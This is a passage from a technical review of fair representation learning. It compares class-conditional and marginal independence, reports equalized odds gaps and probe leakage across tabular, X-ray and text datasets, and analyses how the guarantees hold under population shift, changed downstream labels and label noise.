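Five of the seven tasks used sex as the sensitive attribute. They were to predict high income (Adult), a high-level occupation (Dutch census), credit default (Taiwan credit), fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The COMPAS task was to predict reoffending, and the two groups were African-American and white defendants. The Communities and Crime task was to predict whether a community's violent crime rate was above the median, and the two groups were communities with a larger or smaller Black share of the population.

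For the main results, the researchers deleted half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate, which made the base rates more unequal. Afterwards, 6% of women and 31% of men in Adult had high incomes. Each classifier used the threshold that gave the largest difference between true and false positive rates on validation data. The table shows the equalized odds gap in percentage points and the AUROC for predicting the label, with the flows at their strongest setting.

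| Data | Gap, ordinary | Gap, marginal | Gap, class-conditional | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 40 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
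| Edema | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Class-conditional training reduced the equalized odds gap on six of the seven tasks and never lowered AUROC by more than 0.03. Marginal training reduced the parity gap to 5 points or less on every task, but it widened the equalized odds gap on four. It also lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data.

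On the other three tasks, marginal training narrowed the equalized odds gap. The edema results at different strengths suggest why. As the researchers raised the strength from 0.05 to 0.50 and then to 0.95, the parity gap fell from 13 points to 7 and then 1, while the equalized odds gap fell from 9 points to 2 and then rose to 5. Base rates in the test data differ by about 10 points, so by McNamara's identity, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds and whose true and false positive rates differ by about 0.5 has a parity gap of about 5 points. Ordinary training left a parity gap of 15 points, so reducing it towards zero took the classifier through a range where equalized odds nearly held. A hospital could choose a strength in that range, but it would need labels to find one, and with labels it could condition on them directly.

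The exception is Communities and Crime, the dataset with the very small cell. It has only 1,994 rows in all, and the gap's standard deviation across the three seeds was 16 points, so this result is too noisy to be evidence for or against the method.

### What the same representations would allow

Those gaps were measured on only one classifier per representation. To test others, Parikh and colleagues trained new probes (a logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks) on held-out data. The next table gives the best probe's AUROC within label classes. By the earlier inequality T ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2a), some classifier on that representation must have a gap at least as large as the number in brackets, given in points.

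| Data | Ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 (86) | 0.85 (45) | 0.55 (5) |
| Dutch census | 0.77 (32) | 0.79 (35) | 0.56 (6) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.66 (18) | 0.73 (27) | 0.57 (7) |
| Taiwan credit | 0.62 (13) | 0.69 (21) | 0.53 (3) |
| COMPAS | 0.65 (16) | 0.63 (14) | 0.54 (4) |
| Edema | 0.98 (80) | 0.63 (14) | 0.59 (9) |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.98 (80) | 0.65 (16) | 0.62 (13) |

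On three datasets, marginal training made the group easier to detect within label classes than ordinary training did. On the Dutch census data, the within-class score rose gradually from 0.61 to 0.79 as the strength of marginal training increased, and the equalized odds gap rose from about the level of ordinary training to 31 points.

After ordinary training on the X-rays, the edema classifier had a gap of 10 points, but some other classifier on the same representation would have a gap of at least 80. Class-conditional training narrowed this difference without eliminating it. Within each diagnosis, probes predicting the sensitive attribute from the edema classifier's score were close to chance, at about 0.51, while probes using the full representation reached 0.59. The hospital's own classifier could therefore be almost fair while a later user's classifier had a gap of 9 points or more.

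The probes may also have missed real differences. On Communities and Crime, a score of 0.57 would limit any classifier's gap to 14 points if the probe were optimal, but the measured gap was 28. Sampling error may explain part of this discrepancy, but the probes also had at most 199 communities to train on, which may have been too few. A similar discrepancy appeared on Adult when the researchers deleted three quarters of the high-earning women instead of half. The within-class score stayed at 0.55, which would limit the gap to 10 points if the probe were optimal, but the measured gap was 20. I estimate that the probes then had only about 50 high-earning women in their training data.

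An appendix table with per-seed results for the class-conditional runs doesn't match the main results. It shows gaps of 41 to 48 points on Adult instead of 8, and 12 points on COMPAS instead of 4. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The within-class probe scores in that table are also higher, at 0.78 to 0.83 on Adult, so these runs may have used a less effective configuration. The larger gaps come with more within-class leakage, as the theory predicts, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about how reliably the method removes that leakage.

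### Other tests of class-conditional training

In an earlier comparison on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, Zhao and colleagues tested their pair of adversaries, one for each label class, against LAFTR's single adversary and an adversary that aims at marginal independence. On Adult, all the class-conditional methods reached a small equalized odds gap, and the paired adversaries did better than LAFTR's single one. The researchers attribute the advantage to stronger competition for the encoder and to the adversaries' cross-entropy loss. The marginal adversary reduced the parity gap the most. On COMPAS, every method made more errors as its trade-off weight increased.

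Another goal was for the two groups to have the same overall error rate, which equalized odds doesn't guarantee. When equalized odds holds, the difference in error rates is the base-rate difference multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. On the Adult dataset, the error rates for men and women differed by around 12 percentage points under most methods. A version that gave equal weight to errors on positives and negatives reduced this difference almost to zero but made more errors overall. These experiments measured the classifier trained with the encoder, so they don't show what someone such as a bank could do by later training its own classifier on the representations.

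Images give a similar picture on a much smaller scale. Hwa and colleagues repeated their comparison of the two targets on 1,270 photographs of faces, where the task was to predict sex and the sensitive attribute was skin type. They measured the average difference in true positive rates between skin types, and how strongly the features depended on skin type overall:

| Training | Average gap in true positive rates | Dependence on skin type |
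|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5 points | 0.326 |
| Prediction constrained, given the label | 9.9 points | 0.120 |
| Representation constrained, given the label | 5.0 points | 0.076 |
| Mutual information minimized, without the label | 8.4 points | 0.022 |
| Features made uncorrelated with skin type | 5.3 points | 0.170 |

The method whose features depended least on skin type overall had a larger gap than the method in the last row, whose features depended on it far more. The exact order is uncertain because each method had five runs, with standard deviations of up to 6 points, but the table doesn't support using overall dependence as a substitute for measuring the gap.

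### Small gaps that prove little

A classifier that makes the same prediction for nearly everyone has a small equalized odds gap, whatever the representation contains. This affects the Adult results. At the threshold used for the main table, marginal training had a gap of 40 points. At the default threshold of 0.5, its gap was 6 points, the same as for class-conditional training, while ordinary training had a gap of 39. But at 0.5 the marginally trained classifier predicted a high income for very few people. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with about 77% for a rule that predicts a low income for everyone.

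Choosing a model by its fairness score can lead to the same problem. Leteno and colleagues selected models with a measure that combines accuracy and fairness. For one very weak setting on a tweet dataset, they selected a classifier with a gap of half a point but only 50.4% accuracy on a balanced two-way task. The classifier had barely started to learn, and an attacker could still recover the sensitive attribute from its representation 85.7% of the time.

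A useful classifier can also have a small equalized odds gap on a representation that leaks the sensitive attribute. When Parikh and colleagues trained with adversaries instead of flows, the edema classifier kept an AUROC of 0.84 and had a gap of only 3 points. But among patients without edema, probes still detected sex with an AUROC of 0.95, so some other classifier on the same representation would have a gap of at least 68 points. Giving the adversary the label left leakage about the same, and the edema classifier's gap was 7 points.

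They also tried 51 configurations of other methods on edema, with one seed each and leakage measured overall. Three of the results bear on how an auditor should test a representation:

- A nonlinear extension of LEACE left linear probes near chance, but nonlinear probes reached AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91.
- Obliviator brought every probe close to chance, but the AUROC for detecting edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.
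- Encoders that add random noise passed when the probe saw one noisy copy of each representation. They failed when it saw the average or several copies. A bureau that encodes the same applicant afresh for each bank could reveal the group this way if the banks pooled their copies.

Matching the groups' average scores within each label class did not ensure equalized odds either. When the researchers penalized differences in these averages on the Dutch census data, the differences fell to zero, but the equalized odds gap rose from about 5 points to 8 because the groups' score distributions still had different shapes.

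### Leakage and fairness in text classification

The best-known negative result comes from *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Aili Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022), which compared eight training methods on two tasks using pretrained text models. One task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the sensitive attribute was whether its author wrote in African American or Standard American English. The other was to predict which of 28 professions an online biography described, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

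They measured leakage as an attacker's accuracy over everyone together. For fairness, they took the difference in true positive rates for each label and combined the differences as a root mean square. With two labels, this combines the gaps in true and false positive rates, so it is close to an equalized odds gap. The averages over five runs were:

| Method | Independence sought | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
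|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | Within classes, linear only | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | Marginal | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Gate, which receives the attribute as an input | None | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| FairBatch, which resamples the data | None | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Equal-opportunity penalty on the losses | None | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
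| Contrastive, marginal | Marginal | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, class-conditional | Class-conditional | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

Gate's representations reveal the attribute completely, yet its gaps are among the smallest. On biographies, the two contrastive methods leak the least but hardly improve on ordinary training. The correlation between fairness of the representation and fairness of the predictions was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to each method's runs and drew 20,000 points from each of five groups of methods. This sampling adds no evidence beyond the 40 runs on each task.

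Shen and colleagues concluded that fair representations don't imply fair predictions. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites this conclusion as evidence that fairness is independent of whether an attribute is detectable, although its own experiments are about word associations.

### Why this doesn't contradict the proof

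The guarantee applies when the representation reveals nothing about the group within each label class. For the biographies, this would mean that nobody could guess gender from Z more accurately than from profession alone. Based on the gender counts in the paper's training data, guessing the more common gender for each profession is right about 63% of the time. The least leaky method had a leakage of 76.3%. Unless the test data have a very different mix, all eight representations revealed gender within professions, so the guarantee applies to none of them.

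Close alignment would have been hard to achieve on this task. A class-conditional method has to align the representations of men and women within each of 28 professions, and the smallest group, female rappers, has only 88 of the roughly 257,000 people in the training data. When Shen and colleagues reduced the task to two professions, contrastive training had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but with eight professions it had the worst.

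For tweets, the meaning of the leakage figures depends on which tweets the attackers classified. In the training data, 80% of happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of sad tweets are in Standard American English, so an attacker who knows only the label can guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time. If the attackers classified these tweets, the class-conditional method's leakage of 80.1% would be consistent with independence within classes. The development and test tweets are balanced, so the label doesn't help in guessing the dialect, and exact independence within classes would mean a leakage of 50%.

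Shen and colleagues don't say which set they used to measure leakage, even in their appendix on the attackers, so the match with 80% may be a coincidence. Leteno and colleagues, who reuse these figures, define leakage as accuracy on a test set. If Shen and colleagues also used a test set, the class-conditional method left much information about the sensitive attribute within classes.

The attackers weren't optimal, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, and their results show that the shortfall matters. The marginal contrastive method's sentiment classifier was 75.8% accurate, with a gap of 11.9 points. Suppose it predicted "happy" more often for African American English by that amount among both happy and sad tweets, as the skewed training data would encourage. Guessing the dialect from the predicted sentiment alone would then be about 56% accurate on balanced tweets or 71% on skewed ones.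 The attacker was only 54.2% accurate, even though it had the whole representation as input. The researchers found that nonlinear attackers with different architectures gave similar results, but they tested this only on the ordinary model, not on the models trained to hide the dialect.

Gate's results are also consistent with the proof. A classifier can be fair even on a representation that contains A, so overall leakage may correlate only weakly with one classifier's gap. But this weak correlation undermines the common practice of reducing overall leakage and assuming that predictions will become fairer.

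In later text experiments, the gap again did not closely follow leakage. Leteno and colleagues used the same two datasets and mainly targeted marginal independence. On tweets, their method had a gap of 8.6 points, compared with 38.8 for ordinary training, although leakage fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%. On biographies, making the penalty a hundred times stronger cut leakage from 96.7% to 77.7%, but the gap rose slightly, from 11.0 to 12.1 points, and accuracy fell by about a point.

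The same pattern appeared with newer embeddings. With representations from a model built on the language model Mistral, ordinary training on biographies produced a gap of 13.9 points and leakage of 97.9%. Gate combined with balanced training produced the smallest gap, 7.3 points, with leakage of 99.9%. Neither text study measured leakage separately for each sentiment or profession, so neither tested whether the gap shrinks as *within-class* leakage falls.

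## Does the guarantee survive a change of population?

A bureau usually trains its encoder on one population and releases it for another, such as next year's applicants or people in a different city. The guarantee still holds if only the base rates or group sizes change. It can fail if the mix of people among one group's repayers or defaulters changes.

### When only base rates or group sizes change

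Three things describe a population here: the size of each group, the base rate in each group, and the distribution of inputs X in each of the four cells, meaning the combinations of label and group. In a base-rate shift, the base rates change and the group sizes may too, but the distributions within the cells stay fixed. If P is the old population and Q the new one, then for every group a and label y

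Q(X | Y = y, A = a) = P(X | Y = y, A = a).

The encoder doesn't change, so the same inputs still produce the same codes. For every set S of codes, this gives

Q(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = a).

If class-conditional independence held in the old population, the right-hand side is the same for every group, and so is the left-hand side. Class-conditional independence therefore also holds in the new population.

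The argument also holds for approximate independence. The largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z within a label class, and a base-rate shift doesn't change those distributions. A bureau that has certified a limit of 5 points can therefore keep promising it after the shift.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the matching result for a fixed classifier: if it satisfies equalized odds before a base-rate shift, it still does afterwards. But a bank may retrain its classifier when base rates change, and the result doesn't cover the new classifier. In the earlier example, the two groups' repayers have different mixes of codes, but the most accurate rule, approving codes of at least 1, has no gap. If the base rates fall from 60% and 30% to 50% and 20%, that rule still has no gap, but the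 most accurate rule is now to approve only code 2, which approves 60% of group 0's repayers and 30% of group 1's. Class-conditional independence would prevent this gap because it guarantees equalized odds for every classifier the bank might switch to.

Demographic parity has no such protection. When a group's base rate rises by one point, its approval rate changes by TPR − FPR points. The bank that foresaw every repayment and approved 45% of each group had true and false positive rates of 75% and 0% in group 0, and 100% and 21% in group 1. If group 1's base rate rises from 30% to 50% and these rates stay the same, the bank approves 61% of group 1, and a parity gap of 16 points opens. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier keeps parity only if the two groups' base rates move in one particular ratio. To keep parity here, group 0's base rate would have to rise by 21 points at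 the same time.

Two recent tests confirm that the result holds for trained models. In the experiment by Parikh and colleagues where marginal training lost parity as the base rates diverged, class-conditional training kept the equalized odds gap small, going from 5 points to 3. On synthetic data, Asiaee and Aryan found an equalized odds gap of about 3 points at every size of shift, while the parity gap rose from near zero to over 20 points. Both tests held the distributions within the cells fixed by design, so they can't show how often real populations change in this way.

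### When the mix within a label class changes

Suppose a hospital's encoder gives a high code to 90% of patients with severe disease, 50% of patients with mild disease and 10% of healthy people, regardless of group. The label records only whether someone has the disease. At first, half of each group's cases are mild, so a classifier that flags high codes detects 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of cases in both groups.

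Later, 80% of group 1's cases are mild. The group's detection rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%, so a 12-point gap opens between the groups. Neither the encoder nor the classifier has changed, and the disease may be as common as before. This is a within-class shift. In this example, it would create no gap if both groups changed in the same way, since both detection rates would fall to 58%.

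The two kinds of change can easily occur together. Parikh and colleagues mention that a base-rate shift could result from new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. If the newly diagnosed patients have milder disease than the others, the new criteria also change the mix of cases.

The damage depends on how far each group's codes have moved. Within one label class, let δ₀ and δ₁ be the total variation distances between each group's old and new distributions of Z. By the triangle inequality,

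new worst gap ≤ old worst gap + δ₀ + δ₁.

In the hospital example, the old gap is zero, group 0 hasn't moved, and group 1 has moved by 0.12, so the bound is exact.

A gap can also open when the groups become more alike. Parikh and colleagues point out that if one group's cases are milder than the other's during training, the encoder has to give patients with different severities the same code, depending on their group. Suppose 80% of group 1's cases were already mild when the hospital trained its encoder. To reach a 70% detection rate in both groups, the encoder might give a high code to 65% of group 1's mild cases instead of 50%. If group 1's cases later become half mild and half severe, like group 0's, its detection rate rises to 77.5%, which is 7.5 points above group 0's.

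A hospital may not notice a within-class shift without new labels. Asiaee and Aryan show that after a pure base-rate shift, it can estimate the new base rates and overall error from unlabelled data, because the old true and false positive rates still apply. After a within-class shift, the same calculation can give wrong answers. If 30% of group 1 has the disease, the classifier flags 28% of the group before the mix changes and 24.4% afterwards. If the hospital assumed that the detection rate was still 70%, it would conclude that only 24% of the group now had the disease and that the classifier was still fair. A labelled sample from the new population would reveal the mistake.

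### A population that defeats almost any classifier

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the chance of a positive label for each input stays the same. Lechner and colleagues ask how unfair a classifier can become if the inputs can follow any distribution. They assume that the input fully determines the label.

Their Claim 1 concerns demographic parity. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same decision, it must approve some people in one group and refuse some in the other. In a population made up of only those people, the gap in approval rates between the groups is 100 percentage points.

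Claim 2 makes a similar argument for equalized odds. It covers every classifier that approves some people, refuses others, and is neither always right nor always wrong. The proof runs as follows:

1. There are four possible outcomes: approved repayers, refused repayers, approved defaulters and refused defaulters. At least three of them must occur, because any two alone would make the classifier perfect, always wrong or constant, or would give everyone the same label.
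2. Two of those three outcomes share a label. Suppose they are approved repayers and refused repayers.
3. If both groups contain repayers, there must be approved repayers in one group and refused repayers in the other.
4. In a population where these are the only repayers, the true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

Lechner and colleagues give the resulting unfairness as at least 0.5 because they average the two differences in error rates, but the true positive gap is 100 percentage points. Their constructed population contains no defaulters, though adding some wouldn't change the true positive rates. If one group can have no repayers, the proof relies on their convention of treating a missing error rate as zero, which makes the result much less meaningful.

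By Corollary 2, a representation that allows even one classifier of this kind can't guarantee equalized odds in every population, even if the labelling rule never changes. The only representations that can are those that give everyone the same code and those with two codes that match the labels perfectly.

This doesn't contradict the result for base-rate shifts, because the two results allow different changes:

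| Kind of change | What stays fixed | What can change | Does class-conditional independence survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | The distribution of inputs within each cell | Base rates and group sizes | Yes |
| Within-class shift | Nothing in particular | The mix of people within a cell | Only if the groups' codes still match within each class |
| Covariate shift | The chance of a positive label for each input | The distribution of inputs, including the mix within cells | Not in general |

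With the original three-code encoder, a bank that approves codes of at least 1 refuses 10% of the repayers in each group. To construct the population in Claim 2, we would keep only the refused repayers from group 1 and only the approved repayers from group 0. This moves the distribution of repayers' codes by 0.9 in group 1 and by 0.1 in group 0, which together allow a gap of exactly 100 points. A base-rate shift, by contrast, moves neither distribution.

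Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, acknowledge that such an extreme selection of applicants is unlikely in practice, but they expect any shift to affect fairness to some degree. That is too pessimistic for equalized odds, since a pure base-rate shift leaves it intact. But they are right to recommend that a fairness guarantee specify the tasks and populations it covers. The guarantee from class-conditional independence covers every population in which the codes have the same distribution within each cell as before.

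### Does the label cause the inputs?

Whether the cells are likely to stay fixed depends partly on what causes what. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses the example of detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the sensitive attribute. Pneumonia causes the signs on the X-ray, so the label causes the input. Predicting the label from the input is called anti-causal because it goes from effect to cause. If pneumonia becomes more common among women, the X-rays of women with pneumonia should still look much the same, so the fixed-cell assumption is plausible.

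A change of population is less likely to alter only the base rates when the inputs cause the label, as when a model predicts heart disease from risk factors. Suppose 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop the disease, and half the people in each sensitive group smoke. Smokers then account for 80% of the cases and 40% of the healthy people in both groups, so a representation that records only smoking is independent of group given the label. If smoking falls to 20% in group 1, smokers account for 50% of its cases and 14% of its healthy people. A classifier that flags smokers now has gaps of 30 points in true positive rates and 26 points in false positive rates, although the disease rates among smokers and non-smokers have not changed. The fall in smoking reduced group 1's base rate, but it also reduced the share of smokers among both its cases and its healthy people.

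Makar and D'Amour prove that, in the anti-causal case, a classifier whose scores satisfy equalized odds keeps the same average loss when the link between group and label changes, as long as the overall share of positives stays fixed. The average loss is a weighted average of the losses for the four combinations of group and label. Equalized odds makes the two groups' losses equal within each label class, so moving weight between groups within a class doesn't change the average.

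Their analysis also assumes that the disease and the sensitive attribute don't interact much in producing the input. They give electrocardiograms as a counterexample, since heart conditions look very different in children and adults. The base-rate argument doesn't need this assumption. Inputs can differ between combinations of label and sensitive attribute, as long as the distribution of inputs within each combination stays the same when the population changes.

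Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a different requirement: a prediction shouldn't change if the sensitive attribute had been different and everything it doesn't influence had stayed the same. They prove that the kind of independence this implies depends on the causal structure:

| Causal structure | Independence that follows |
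|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Equalized odds |
| The inputs cause the label, and a hidden common cause may link the label to the attribute | Demographic parity |
| The inputs cause the label, and the link to the attribute is purely spurious and comes only from how people entered the data | Equalized odds |

The theorem gives a reason to prefer class-conditional independence in anti-causal tasks, where the label causes the features. But invariance to the attribute implies this independence, not the reverse, so a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still depend on the attribute in the way that invariance is meant to exclude. In causal tasks, where the features cause the label, enforcing class-conditional independence may discard useful information without achieving the intended invariance.

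The guarantee also depends on how people enter the data. Selection based only on label and group changes the base rates and group sizes, but not the distribution of inputs within each combination of label and group. Selection that also depends on the inputs can change that distribution. This happens in lending, because a bureau has repayment records only for people whom some lender approved, largely on the basis of their income and debts. Borrowers who repaid may differ from applicants who would repay, and the difference may be larger in one group. Representations that are independent of group given the label among borrowers could therefore lack that independence among applicants from the first day of use.

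Asiaee and Aryan list credit risk among the areas where fixed cells are plausible, but this is debatable because causation in credit data runs in both directions. A person's payment history partly reflects how reliable they already were, while their income helps determine whether they can repay. A factory closure that cuts incomes mainly in one group changes both that group's base rate and the mix of people within its cells.

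### What happened in hospitals

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two real changes of population. They used models not trained for class-conditional independence, so the results show how populations change but don't test how well the guarantee holds.

Researchers trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using about 12,000 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on the American test cases and 13 points on the Colombian ones.

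To find out why, they tested separately for changes in the patients' age and sex, in how common each condition was among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same condition, age and sex. All three had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40, and three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency. In the image data, for example, the typical case among women over 65 with one of the conditions had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States, though this comparison involved only 79 patients.

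The cells changed even though this task was anti-causal, meaning that the disease causes what appears in the photograph. This causal direction makes fixed cells more plausible, but a photograph also depends on the camera and how the clinic uses it.

The other change took place within a single Boston hospital. The researchers trained a model on 80% of 17,641 patients from its general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days. They tested it on another 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients from the cardiac units. The difference in accuracy between the sexes was 1 point in the general units and 2.7 points in the cardiac units. The largest difference between age groups stayed at about 7 points. However, the model performed relatively poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units, a change that the size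 of the age gap doesn't show.

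## What if the downstream label is different or wrong, or other inputs are added?

Even when the population doesn't change, the guarantee covers only the original label and predictions made from the representations alone. Error rates can differ between groups if a user predicts a different label, if the recorded labels are wrong, or if the user combines the representations with other data.

### Two labels, one representation

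Suppose an insurer buys the bureau's codes to predict which applicants will make an insurance claim. Out of 100 applicants in each group:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repays, makes a claim | 12 | 6 |
| Repays, makes no claim | 48 | 24 |
| Defaults, makes a claim | 20 | 35 |
| Defaults, makes no claim | 20 | 35 |

In both groups, 20% of repayers and 50% of defaulters make a claim. A representation that reveals repayment and claims exactly is therefore independent of group given repayment, so no bank can use it to create a gap between the groups' error rates on loans. Now suppose the insurer offers a cheap policy to everyone whose representation indicates repayment. It accepts 38% of group 0 and 15% of group 1 among people who will make a claim, and 71% and 41% among those who won't.

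Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues shows that this problem is general. Take two labels for the same population, at least one of which has different base rates in the two groups. No representation can allow perfect prediction of both labels and also guarantee equalized odds for both, whatever classifier a user builds. The proof treats each true label as a classifier for the other task:

1. If Z allows perfect prediction of both labels, some rule on Z always outputs Y₁ and another always outputs Y₂.
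2. Every rule on Z satisfies equalized odds for Y₁, including the one that outputs Y₂. So among people with Y₁ = 1, the share with Y₂ = 1 is the same in both groups, and likewise among people with Y₁ = 0.
3. By the same argument with the labels swapped, the share with Y₁ = 1 is the same in both groups among people with Y₂ = 1, and among people with Y₂ = 0.
4. Each label pair, such as "repays, makes a claim", makes up some share of a group. Steps 2 and 3 fix the ratios between these shares, and the shares add up to 1, so they are the same in both groups. Both labels then have equal base rates, which contradicts the assumption.

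The insurance table passes step 2 but fails step 3, because 38% of group 0's claimants repay and only 15% of group 1's do.

Step 4 fails if the two labels always agree or always disagree, because then no ratio connects the two pairs of label values that occur. The 2021 lemma excludes identical labels but not opposite ones. Suppose one user predicts repayment and another predicts default. A representation that reveals whether someone repays lets both predict perfectly and creates no gap for either, even if the groups' repayment rates are 60% and 30%. Lechner and Ben-David corrected this in 2022 by requiring that the labels not be identical or exact opposites.

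They left a quantitative version, for imperfect predictions, to future work. The earlier formula for overall leakage provides one. If Z is independent of group given Y₁, the total variation distance between the groups' overall distributions of Z equals the base-rate difference for Y₁ multiplied by D₁, the distance between the codes of people with Y₁ = 1 and Y₁ = 0. The same holds for Y₂, so

|base-rate difference for Y₁| · D₁ = |base-rate difference for Y₂| · D₂.

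In the table, the groups' base rates differ by 30 percentage points for repayment and 9 for claims. Since D₂ can't exceed 1, D₁ can't exceed 0.3, which limits the balanced accuracy of predicting repayment to 65%. The bureau can reach this limit with a code that contains only whether a person will make a claim. If the groups had equal base rates for claims, a code safe for both tasks would be useless for predicting repayment.

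The theorem is about protection from malicious users. If a representation reveals both the bank's outcome and the insurer's, and each company wants the fewest errors, each will predict its own label perfectly and so satisfy equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues call the search for generic fair representations "basically a futile effort", which is too strong for a bureau that worries only about users who want accuracy.

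### What a bureau can promise for an unknown label

In *Fair Representation*, Shen and colleagues ask what a data owner can guarantee without knowing the downstream label. Their guarantee requires Z to be nearly independent of group overall and to predict the label well.

If the code Z predicts repayment perfectly and has exactly the same distribution in both groups, equalized odds follows. Perfect prediction means that the repayers are exactly the people whose codes fall in some set R. Because Z has the same distribution in both groups, so does the part of it inside R, which gives class-conditional independence. The probability of R is also each group's base rate, so the exact guarantee applies only when base rates are equal. Lechner and colleagues' theorem leaves this case open.

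Suppose the conditions hold only approximately. Let α be the distance between the groups' overall distributions of Z, and let β be one minus the distance between the label classes' distributions of Z. Shen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a constant times the larger of α and β, where the constant depends on the base rates and group sizes. They calculate the exact worst case with a linear program, which maximizes a quantity under linear constraints.

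The guarantee is useful when the label and the group are unrelated. In images of objects on a robotic arm, with the object's colour as the sensitive attribute, the worst-case limits on the gaps for three unrelated labels were between 11 and 34 points, and the measured gaps were about 1 point or less. On Adult, where the base rates differ by 19.5 points, the limit on the true positive gap was 100 points, the largest gap possible. The measured gap was only 4 points, but the classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 68%.

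A bureau can't check the second condition until a user names a task and someone collects labels for it. Calculating α also relies on a trained adversary, which may be too weak.

Creager (2023) reports a direct test of LAFTR on new labels in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*. The data were insurance claims and physicians' records for over 60,000 patients, and the sensitive attribute was whether a patient was older or younger than 70. The researchers trained the encoder for equalized odds on the Charlson Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next few years. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict claims for ten medical conditions.

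The differences in true and false positive rates added up to 16 points on average, compared with 26 for classifiers trained directly on the data. LAFTR had the smallest gap of the five methods on seven of the ten conditions, but on one condition its gap was 44 points. Alignment on one label can therefore reduce the gap on related labels, but it doesn't guarantee equalized odds for them.

### When the record is wrong

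Equalized odds compares predictions with the recorded label, which may differ from the true outcome. Suppose a hospital's records never list a healthy person as ill, but they miss 30% of real cases in group 1 and none in group 0. The encoder's representation is exactly independent of group given the recorded label, and in each group a classifier flags 80% of recorded cases and 20% of everyone else.

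If the predictions depend on the true illness only through the record, the classifier flags 80% of group 0's real cases. In group 1, the true positive rate is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The records show no gap, but the real gap is 18 points. It equals the share of cases missing from the record (0.3) multiplied by the difference between the recorded true and false positive rates (0.6).

That assumption is often unrealistic, because an illness causes symptoms whether or not a doctor records it. Suppose instead that group 1's missed cases look exactly like its recorded ones. The classifier then flags 80% of real cases in both groups, but the gap now appears among healthy people. If 30 of every 100 people in group 1 are ill and 9 of those cases are missed, the record lists 79 people as healthy, including those 9. The classifier flags 20% of the 79 but 80% of the 9, so it flags only 12% of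 the 70 people who are truly healthy, compared with 20% in group 0.

Records can also mislead when they are equally incomplete in both groups. Suppose the record misses 30% of cases in each group, the true base rates are 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and missed cases again look like recorded ones. A classifier that flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups satisfies equalized odds for the true outcome. But among people listed as healthy, it flags 39% in group 0 and 27% in group 1, because missed cases make up a larger share of that list in group 0. Training on these records would push the encoder to remove a difference that comes only from the record-keeping.

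Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which the group with faulty labels ends up with the higher true positive rate. Group A's labels are all correct, and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier constrained to have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels reaches 50% in both groups, but its rates on the true labels are 50% in group A and 67% in group B. Without the constraint, the most accurate classifier would find all of group A's positives and the same 67% of group B's, so the constraint harms group A without helping group B.

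Wang and colleagues correct both the training loss and the fairness constraint for each group's rate of labelling errors. One version of their method assumes these rates are known, and another estimates them. Their corrections apply to a classifier, but a bureau that trains an encoder on faulty labels has the same problem. It can't solve this problem by making the encoder's representations more exactly independent of group given the recorded label.

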